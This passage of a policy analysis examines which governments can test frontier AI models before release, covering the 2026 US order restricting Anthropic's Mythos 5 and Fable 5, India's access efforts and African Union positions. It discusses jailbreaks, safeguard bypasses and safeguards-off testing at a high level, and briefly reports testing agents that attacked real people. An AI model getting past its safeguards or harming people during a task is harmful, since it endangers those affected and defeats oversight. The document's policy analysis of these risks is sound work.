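Both exercises dealt largely with fraud, privacy and ordinary crime. They produced much less evidence on hacking and biological weapons, the main concerns of pre-deployment testing. In the first exercise, Japan and South Korea translated some hacking tests, and Britain led trials on Mistral Large, partly to see whether the model's skill changed with the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), has no hacking scores by language. In the agent exercise, the British-led hacking tests compared settings such as the computing budget and the available tools, but not languages. Neither exercise included biological weapons, although the version of the summary on the Singapore institute's website lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas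 where evaluations should account for language.

Language probably matters less in tests of what a model can do. A software flaw is the same in every country, and testers measuring a model's full ability can use whichever language brings out its best performance. There may be exceptions, since some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests could understate the knowledge a model can draw on.

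Language matters more for tests of safeguards, because an attacker can choose the language. A model with weak safeguards in Telugu is a problem for Britain as well as for India. Britain and the United States therefore have their own reasons to test in many languages, regardless of which countries belong to the Network.

Governments may contribute most through their knowledge of local conditions. The Forum notes that an answer that is low-risk in one country could give real help to an attacker in another with weaker controls on biological materials. A health or security ministry is likely to know where its own controls are weak but would be reluctant to tell a foreign company's contractor.

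But these tests are also the hardest to share. Few people have both the expert knowledge of biology or hacking and the native fluency that the tests require. Each extra translator or annotation service adds a risk that dangerous material could leak, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions. The Forum calls safety institutes "natural partners" for this work because they can bring the experts together and provide secure facilities. This arrangement would help India, which has an institute, more than the many governments that have none.

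## The US restrictions on Mythos 5 and the security case for narrow access

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, out of concern that the models could help hackers. It withdrew the ban within three weeks, but officials apparently kept influencing who could access the models most capable of hacking. Most of the dispute was about defensive use, but the ban also applied to foreign testers. The concerns behind it are also the main security reasons for limiting pre-deployment testing to very few governments.

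### Project Glasswing and the June order

Anthropic restricted access before the government did. In early April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. It supplied the model through Project Glasswing, which lets approved organisations fix their own code before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

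On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing in more than 15 countries, which it did not name. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Around the same time, it offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

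Anthropic then launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, for approved users. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. That day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, even its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

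Anthropic disputed the grounds for the directive. In the demonstration it had reviewed, researchers asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that other public models could do the same. It adds that the US government, AISI and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

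Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not, as far as is known, published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the order was also legally unusual. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered every foreigner. Under the order's reading of the law, an official in Nairobi who sends one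 question to a model on an American server receives an export.

### How the government eased the order

While the ban was in force, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to a Reuters report cited in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). The summit is not known to have produced any criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Chatham House warned that a scheme limited to certain countries would deepen fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without. On 17 June, as the summit ended, China's top diplomat invited every country to join a new AI organisation.

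Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick also let the listed organisations' foreign employees use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Access now depended much more on a person's employer than on their nationality, so a Brazilian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, while Brazil's central bank could not.

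OpenAI came under similar pressure. On the same day, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also planned to give government partners more access to evaluate models before release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The episode therefore probably strengthened the US government's position as a tester.

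Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 initially returned only to US organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes continuing talks with the government about Glasswing's other members, including international ones. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much control the White House had after that. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), which relayed the story, sided with CNBC's sources. Those sources were anonymous,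 but both companies had just changed major releases to suit the government, which is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary arrangement.

The government completed its testing framework in August but did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were.

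The EU nearly got access to Mythos 5 in June, but had to wait about three months for it. On 10 September a spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Approved organisations had been using Mythos 5 since June, so this was not pre-deployment testing. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, but it is unclear whether the agency received it before then.

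By early December there was still no known public rule for how a foreign government could become a trusted partner. India was negotiating its own access. A government that gets one model is not assured of getting the next, as AISI found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

### The case for keeping access narrow

A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. Anthropic conceded in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to allow defensive use while preventing offensive use. The government therefore had reason to worry about Mythos 5, whatever the merits of the complaint about Fable 5.

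The most direct danger is that a government uses the model to attack someone. Most governments have intelligence services, and a testing institute would find it hard to refuse a request from its own country's spies. Serious testing also requires a version with the safeguards off, which is what an attacker would want. The best evidence that this could happen comes from the United States, where Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. Other governments with the same tool would surely be tempted to do the same.

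Sharing a model with more governments raises the risk of theft even if those governments are honest. Each new site that holds the model or its login credentials is another target, and thieves will choose the one with the weakest defences. In 2017 attackers built the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals, around a hacking tool widely believed to come from the NSA. If a rich and secretive agency can lose its tools, a new institute with 20 staff can too. The model's findings are also worth stealing. Anthropic says that people now find flaws faster than they can check and fix them, so there are long lists of flaws that attackers could still exploit.

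A government might also pass the model or its output to an ally, a contractor or a friendly company. Export law tries to control this by requiring a licence for each further transfer, but the United States would have trouble enforcing that requirement inside another country's security services. A new government would also inherit whatever its predecessor received.

Testers also produce dangerous information, because a report on how someone got past a model's safeguards can be used as instructions for doing it again. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that person could be a government tester.

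All of these risks grow with the number of people who have to keep a secret. If each government admitted had a 1% chance a year of a serious leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% a year with two governments, 10% with ten and 40% with fifty. The 1% is invented, but whatever the real figure is, the total rises with every government added, even if Kenya or Brazil would keep secrets as well as any other member.

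### What each level of access exposes

How strong these arguments are depends on what a tester actually receives.

| Danger | Queries with safeguards on | Queries with safeguards off | Internal data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive use | Little more than the public product allows | Serious, but the developer can watch and stop it | Small by itself | Unlimited and out of sight |
| Theft | A login that the developer can cancel | The same, with more harmful answers at stake | Trade secrets and details of safeguards | A permanent copy of the model |
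| Onward transfer | Answers only | Answers, which may include working attack code | Documents | The whole model |
| Disclosure of weaknesses | A way past the safeguards | What the model can do without them | Where the developer thinks it is weak | How to train the safeguards away |

Letting testers query a model under supervision exposes far less than giving them its weights. The developer runs the model on its own computers, records every question, limits how many the tester can ask and can end the session at any time. The tester never receives a copy of the model, which addresses most of the concern about theft and much of that about onward transfer, although a tester can still pass on the model's output.

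Supervision does much less to prevent leaks of a model's weaknesses, because testers find ways past safeguards by sending queries. But anyone with an account can look for weaknesses in a public model such as Fable 5, so a government tester adds little to that risk except in the short period before release.

Supervised queries are the safest form of access but also the least informative, because a refusal reveals little about the model's capabilities. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A government that accepts only supervised queries to reassure the US may therefore learn too little to justify the effort.

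Access to model weights is the other extreme, and the security case for keeping it narrow is very strong. But no government is publicly known to have received the weights of a closed frontier model for testing, so this argument applies to a kind of access that excluded governments can mostly do without.

The hard cases are in between, where a tester uses a hosted model with its safeguards off. The tester then has a powerful hacking tool until the session ends. A developer can reduce the danger by confining the tests to simulated targets, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. It could also supply the tasks and the computers, although testers would then be less independent. Neither measure is perfect, but the developer can see how the model is being used, which it could not do if the government had the weights.

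### Which governments the arguments exclude

The objections about offensive use and onward transfer depend on a particular government's aims and allies. They may be decisive against Russia, but they give little reason to exclude Uruguay or Ghana. The June order made no such distinction. Its legal basis was a risk from a few hostile countries, but it also excluded Canadians.

Other objections are about how many governments can test safely. These apply to France as much as to Ghana, so they may justify a limit on the number of governments but give no basis for choosing among them. If only five could be admitted safely, that would not be a reason to choose only rich countries or US allies. Security standards could help with the choice, but governments cannot try to meet a standard that is not public.

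The argument from numbers also looks weaker because Glasswing's two rounds already admitted about 200 organisations. If each had the same invented 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 87%, and adding ten governments would raise it to 88%. This understates the extra risk, since governments attract better spies than most companies do, and pre-release testers may see a model earlier and with fewer safeguards. But for anyone who accepts 200 organisations for defensive use, the number of participants alone is not a good reason to refuse ten governments.

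The security case for narrow access is a weak argument against giving governments a say in the rules, because they can help shape them without access to a model. Some details of tests and thresholds would have to stay secret, but the general standard could be public.

### What narrow access costs

Computer systems in excluded countries remain exposed while other countries repair theirs. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A restricted release therefore provides time to prepare before such models become widespread, which most benefits those who can use that time to fix their systems.

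Glasswing helps outsiders to some extent. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lagos gets the repair with its next update. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software. But these fixes don't protect a tax system that a ministry wrote for itself, or old machines that nobody updates. This gap is a strong argument for wider defensive use but a weaker one for testing access, because testing alone doesn't repair anything.

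Restrictions also lose their value quickly. Chatham House argues that they cannot fully stop valuable technology from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow development. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured on hacking tasks also held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November.

Some governments will not wait that long. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios, for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He doubted this would worry Washington much, since no other country is close to the United States in data centres or chips. He may be right about American power, but American safeguards no longer cover a customer who has moved to a Chinese model.

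Secrecy makes the restrictions harder to accept, because a government that Washington turns away cannot tell whether it failed a security check, lost out to a commercial rival or displeased the president. Even friendly states have complained. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

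Some Americans have the same worry about their own government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving access to its own party's national committee and refusing it to the opposition's. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of public rules and court review. This secrecy does little for security, because publishing the criteria for trusted partners would not help anyone hack a power station.

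The admitted states do not have clean records either. The United States reportedly uses Mythos for attacks, probably lost the tool behind WannaCry, and imposed the June order without a review by other agencies. Britain's institute had to pause its riskiest tests after its agents attacked real people. Admitting another careless government would still increase the risk of leaks, but these failings make it hard to believe that the current testers were chosen for being the most trustworthy.

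### The nuclear bargain

Some writers see a precedent in nuclear technology, where states accepted restraint in return for peaceful access. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bound states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

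An AI version of the nuclear arrangement might offer governments defensive use of restricted models if they promised not to use them for attacks and accepted monitoring. Access would be easier to withdraw than in the nuclear case, because the developer of a hosted model can cut a user off in seconds. Canada had no such control over the research reactor it gave India for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

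The ability to cut users off also worries those who could lose access. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, argues that the United States leased its nuclear expertise rather than sharing it, and that the June order showed AI users to be in the same position. Pakistan's own case is weak support for this complaint, because it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, so the American sanctions it resents had a serious purpose. But the point about leasing also holds for countries that did neither. Lutnick's letters gave foreign users no rights and he could change the list whenever he liked, whereas a treaty at least gives its members terms to appeal to.

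The comparison fails in other ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check that none is missing, but a request to find flaws in a common type of router looks the same whether the person asking owns the router or wants to break into it. Monitoring would also be a greater burden on the recipient. Nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, whereas a central bank that ran its code through a hosted model would be revealing its weaknesses to an American company subject to American law.

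Most excluded governments also have little restraint to offer in exchange for access. The nuclear treaty was worth signing for the great powers partly because it bound countries such as West Germany and Japan, which could have built weapons. Few governments in Africa or Latin America could build a frontier model soon, so a promise from most of them not to build one would be worth very little. Nuclear weapons have spread to only a handful of states in eighty years, whereas open-weight models match a frontier model's abilities within months. Anyone could probably download an equivalent model before diplomats agreed on terms of access to the original.

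The nuclear comparison is least useful for testing. Nuclear inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers voluntarily admit them to a limited number of civilian sites. Governments that ask for pre-deployment testing want to inspect the most advanced AI programmes, but the nuclear powers never agreed to inspections of their most advanced nuclear programmes.

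## India's route to limited access

By early November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, which Indian companies and officials had been requesting since April. No other government in the Global South is publicly known to have obtained comparable access. But CERT-In's purpose is defensive, to look for flaws in Indian software. There is no public evidence that any Indian body has tested a frontier model before its release, and Indian officials have mostly asked for things other than pre-release testing.

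### The institute and the summit

On paper, India has a body that could do pre-deployment testing. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) task the institute with research, drafting standards and safety testing. Each partner institution sets up its own "cell", and IndiaAI calls these cells the institute's "decentralised capacity".

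The institute's network of campuses suits research better than pre-deployment testing. A developer that gives outside testers an unreleased model with its safeguards off will want to limit access to a few named people at one secure site. The institute could meet this requirement by assigning the testing to a single cell, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The institute has no known public budget or staff figure. According to the OECD, the whole IndiaAI Mission has 10,372 crore rupees, which was about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it in March 2024. That also pays for computing, datasets, start-ups and training. Still, 4% of it over the Mission's five years would give the institute about $10 million a year, roughly what most such bodies had in 2024, so money is probably not what limits the institute.

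The institute has produced little visible output. In October 2025 the Mission chose five projects from more than 400 proposals under its "Safe & Trusted AI" programme, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. These are research projects, not tests of frontier models. A year later an opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), was still calling for an institute, although one already officially existed. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, argued in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that India needed the ability to test AI systems independently more than it needed another set of principles.

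The institute could start by testing open-weight models after their release, which requires no one's permission. By February 2026 the Mission's subsidised computing facility had more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, according to the Press Information Bureau. That is about twice as many as a year earlier, and enough to test these models thoroughly. Publishing the tests would also be an inexpensive way to show foreign developers that India has capable testers.

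India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month, the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South. The closing declaration was voluntary and mainly concerned sharing AI's benefits and resources more widely. On evaluation, it took note of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The developers separately promised to evaluate models in more languages, but this promise concerned their own tests and did not offer Indian testers any unreleased models.

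### From April to November

Three Indian payments firms had pressed Anthropic for early access to Mythos by 17 April, soon after the company launched Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cyber defence, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's owner, One97 Communications, wanted to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

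The government negotiated separately. Officials said they would not represent private companies and would limit their talks with Anthropic to national concerns and critical infrastructure, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. In May the government also reportedly asked Anthropic to host its models in India. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) attributed the request to worries about national security, data protection and which country's laws would apply to sensitive information.

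The first success came in early June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, had won places. Nobody has named them. The model was Mythos Preview, the April version, and each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to the Indian news site The Wire.

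Days later, on 12 June, the US order cut all foreigners off from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Other Anthropic models stayed available, so the Indian members of Glasswing should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview. But *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reported that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models until the order stopped them. It is unclear which agencies these were.

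India raised the matter at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, asked for an assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". American officials gave one, according to press coverage collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). The ban was still in force at the time, and neither government is known to have published the terms of the assurance.

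Fable 5 returned to India on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had lifted the export restrictions on both models. But Gupta (2026) wrote in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that the restrictions on Mythos 5 remained, and on 13 July Krishnan still described export controls as a hurdle. CERT-In could not use Mythos 5 in either case, so the disagreement made little practical difference to it.

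Krishnan said India could not wait. CERT-In had set up an isolated test environment, or "war room", where staff used other AI models to search software for flaws and fix them. He called this a "dry run" for Mythos, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He was also encouraging departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. That may matter as much as the choice of model, because departments need money to repair the flaws a model finds.

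Krishnan's figure for the substitute models is hard to interpret because two reports of the same conference give it different meanings. Gupta quoted him as saying the models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing exercise. The difference matters because a weaker model might complete most of a routine checklist and still miss nearly all the difficult flaws, which an attacker with a better model would find. As far as is known, CERT-In has not named the substitutes or published a measurement to support either version.

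On 3 November, IT ministry sources told the news agency PTI that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos itself. They said CERT-In would "slowly route anything we want to test", because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal ran the PTI story as *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, under a summary that cites a senior official as saying CERT-In was using limited datasets in an isolated environment. The sources quoted in the story mention caution but not these restrictions.

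### Defensive use under the name of testing

Indian coverage often describes CERT-In's work as testing, which can mislead because CERT-In uses Mythos to test Indian software, while AISI tests the model itself. CERT-In could still learn a good deal about the model's capabilities and risks, which the ministry's sources expected it to do first. But Anthropic had already been supplying versions of Mythos to approved organisations for months, so CERT-In had no chance to influence a decision to release it.

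CERT-In's reported use of limited datasets restricts what an American company can learn about weaknesses in Indian government systems, whereas AISI isolates models mainly to stop them from harming outsiders. If the summary is right, India has partly solved a problem that any government faces when it runs its code through someone else's model, but Mythos cannot find flaws in the code that India withholds.

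It is also unclear which version CERT-In received. If it was Mythos Preview, the access came about seven months after launch, by which time open-weight models may have been nearly as good at hacking. Mythos 5 would be more useful. According to The New Indian Express, the EU's cybersecurity agency had that model by 10 September. That was almost eight weeks before the news about CERT-In.

The Indian agencies' brief use of Anthropic's latest models in June also seems to have been ordinary use after launch rather than pre-deployment testing. There is no known record of the IndiaAI Safety Institute testing an unreleased frontier model from a foreign developer. A confidential arrangement is possible, but it would be odd for India to hide one, since its officials talked openly about far more modest access.

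### What India asks for

Indian officials' clearest request has been for reliable access. Krishnan told the July conference that India was "one of the trusted countries" exploring a role in Glasswing. In the same weeks he pressed Washington for protection against sudden cut-offs. He argued for India's interests as a customer and did not ask in any of these statements to examine models before release.

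Some Indian commentators wanted firmer terms. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access". He wanted India to get the same treatment as allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra of the company AI&Beyond warned that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. Their complaint is strong because India had an assurance from Washington in June and still had to negotiate for months, with no published standard to meet.

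The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead emphasized every country's right "to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models when he addressed the UN General Assembly in September (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). He added that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

This is more a claim to freedom of action than to a say in common rules. A government that expects to build powerful models has reason to be wary of international testing requirements, which could one day apply to its own companies. Jaishankar did not make that argument, but it may help explain why India's position differs from that of countries with no such plans.

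On 9 November, six days after the news about CERT-In, officials said the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. One official said the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The IndiaAI Mission has approved 20 models from 12 start-ups, including Sarvam and BharatGen.

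The two policies are compatible if departments run their daily work on Indian models and CERT-In uses Mythos only to check selected code. A complete ban would be harder to reconcile with using Mythos, since it could prevent the most sensitive software from being checked with the best available tool for finding flaws.

An official also told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. Like Krishnan's figure, this one had no stated measure. Some of the released models are very small by frontier standards. ZenteiQ's Dhir 2B and 5B appear from their names to have two and five billion parameters, which may be enough for a narrow task.

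Domestic models would protect India against a repeat of June, although the chips that train and run them are still largely American designs. They would offer much less protection against the danger that pre-deployment testing is meant to catch. An attacker can use a foreign frontier model against an Indian power grid even if the grid's operator uses an Indian one, and the government cannot learn what an unreleased American model can do by building an Indian model.

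### Why India got further than others

Anthropic has not publicly explained its choice of Indian organisations, so any account of India's success is partly guesswork. India's size must have helped, because Anthropic was looking for organisations where an attack could affect more than 100 million people, and India's digital identity and payment systems serve far more than that. Indian engineers also write and maintain software for banks and other large companies around the world, so fixing flaws in India may protect those companies' customers in other countries.

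But size does not fully explain India's access. More than 100 million Brazilians use Pix, their central bank's payment system, yet Brazil is not among the 14 countries the Free Press Journal listed in June. India was the only developing country on the list. The list came from press reports and may be incomplete, since Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries without naming them.

India is also Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates cited by Gupta. After the June order, Indian companies began to consider Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen more seriously, since they can run these on their own machines at lower cost. Companies that switch may not come back soon, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory approval. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to argue India's case in Washington, but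 this did not prevent the order, and the company could not overrule the government afterwards.

The remaining factor is India's relations with Washington. India had joined Pax Silica in February, during the New Delhi summit, which gave Krishnan a forum to raise the June cut-off with officials who could act on it. Many poorer governments had no such forum. Still, India does not seem to have had the standing of a close ally, since the EU's agency received Mythos 5 first.

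Size and commercial weight probably mattered most in early June, when Anthropic was drawing up the list. Diplomacy probably mattered more after the order, when the White House had more influence over who got access. If so, India needed both, which makes its route hard to copy. Nigeria and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, but neither is known to be as valuable a customer. A small country with excellent relations with Washington would still lack India's size and commercial weight.

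### What India could not obtain

India's requests had reached very different stages by early December.

| Aim | What it would give India | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos for CERT-In | Defensive use | Obtained; version and terms not public |
| Anthropic's models hosted in India | More control over Indian data | No public sign of agreement |
| Protection from sudden cut-offs | A dependable supply | American assurance in June; no published terms |
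| Indian models for critical sectors | Less dependence on foreign companies | Several models released; a wider push likely |
| Safety tests before models launch in India | Possibly pre-deployment testing | Reportedly under consideration |

Local hosting would be the hardest of these for the United States to accept, because it would normally put a copy of the model's weights in an Indian data centre. Indian data could then stay in the country, but Washington could still order Anthropic, as an American company, to switch the model off.

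India also remains outside the Network, so it has no formal part in the methods that government evaluators are developing together.

A law could give India something closer to testing access. In mid-November the Gujarati outlet Akila News (2026) reported that the government was considering compulsory safety tests before powerful models could launch in India. The public would have about 60 days to comment on the proposals, and legislation might follow in parliament's budget session. The outlet was relaying an earlier report and stressed that nothing was final.

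Such a law would not depend on an invitation from Washington or Anthropic, but a developer could still launch in the United States first and submit the model to India later. Indian testers would then be examining a model that people elsewhere, including attackers, were already using. To test at the same time as AISI, India would have to persuade developers to delay their launches everywhere or share the model early. It would also need to decide whether its own institute would run the tests or developers would send in their own results. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that he wanted an independent regulator with the power to demand tests and delay a release.

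The ministry may settle for less than access to models before release. Ministry sources said in November that sector regulators should go ahead with their own rules, since strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone. Rules for banks or telecoms companies can govern how those firms use a model, but they would not let the government examine it before release.

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that a consultation paper on AI regulation would come out within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

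## African Union members: strategy, capacity and Kenya's seat

The 55-member African Union (AU) has made no known public request to test frontier models before release. In its main documents on AI, it mostly asks for computing power, data, investment and more influence over international rules. Kenya, the only African member of the Network, is not known to have tested an unreleased model. The usual explanation is lack of capacity. This is convincing for tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, but much less so for simpler tests, which a team of six could probably run for less than $1 million a year.

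### What the African Union has asked for

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Most of the strategy's fifteen areas for action concern the use of AI in farming, health, education and government, or the electricity, data centres, datasets and skills that this requires. One deals with safety and security. The AU mainly takes a safe and secure system to be one that keeps intruders out and does not leak data. Its list of threats posed by generative AI, which range from online fraud to risks in critical infrastructure, comes from a British government paper.

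The AU also planned a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence on the subject to study risks to African political systems and infrastructure. It intended to designate its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026.

The strategy proposes an independent ethics board, its closest equivalent to scrutiny before release. The board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems likely to affect African societies. This review would come earlier than AISI's tests, before the system was built, so the board would have only plans to read. The AU proposed no way to make American companies submit them.

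The lack of any request for testing access in 2024 is weak evidence of the AU's position, because Britain had announced its first pre-deployment tests only five months before the AU adopted the strategy. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) is better evidence. Ministers of the Council, which deals with conflicts, met on 16 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The table compares the two documents.

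| Kind of demand | Strategy, July 2024 | Communiqué, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and money | Data centres, cloud services, datasets and a regional AI fund | An African AI fund, computing power, electricity and technology transfer |
| African expertise | A centre of excellence on AI safety and security | A possible centre of excellence on AI, and a network of national AI centres |
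| Say in the rules | African representation in all discussions of AI that affects Africans | Coordinated African positions in global negotiations |
| Testing access | No clear request | No request |

The ministers did support industrial policies that promote "disclosure of source code", which, taken literally, could mean deeper access than AISI is known to receive. But their stated reason was to help Africa catch up technologically, and source code would be of limited use for safety testing because, without the weights, it reveals little about what a model can do.

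Other African agreements on AI have similar priorities. A 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion continental fund for infrastructure, talent and AI companies, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). A year later, the ministers were still asking the AU Commission to speed up the creation of an African AI fund. In February 2026 the Commission signed an agreement with Google on "sovereign AI" and digital capacity, the African Union (2026) announced. In October Russia and African states declared their support for non-discriminatory AI standards and fair access to markets, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. The word "non-discriminatory" is closer to a complaint about exclusion, but the complaint concerns standards and trade.

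Even analysts who wanted more from the Council did not ask for testing. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, urged the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and data centres' use of power and water. These priorities are understandable, because armed groups and governments already use drones in several African wars, while the danger from an unreleased American model is still hypothetical.

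The AU could still ask for testing access. Its Common African Position on AI was unfinished in April, when the ministers told the Commission to hurry. Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* cites the continental strategy as an example of how governments can agree on priorities before the final stages of negotiations. It also warns that a few powers still control the infrastructure and the agenda, even when many countries take part. A common position could give African governments more say in the rules, but it would not oblige any company to let them test a model.

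### Kenya's seat

Philip Thigo is the envoy who represents Kenya in the Network. No known public source gives the size of his staff or his budget for this work. When the Network launched, Thigo said it would help members share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", KBC reported.

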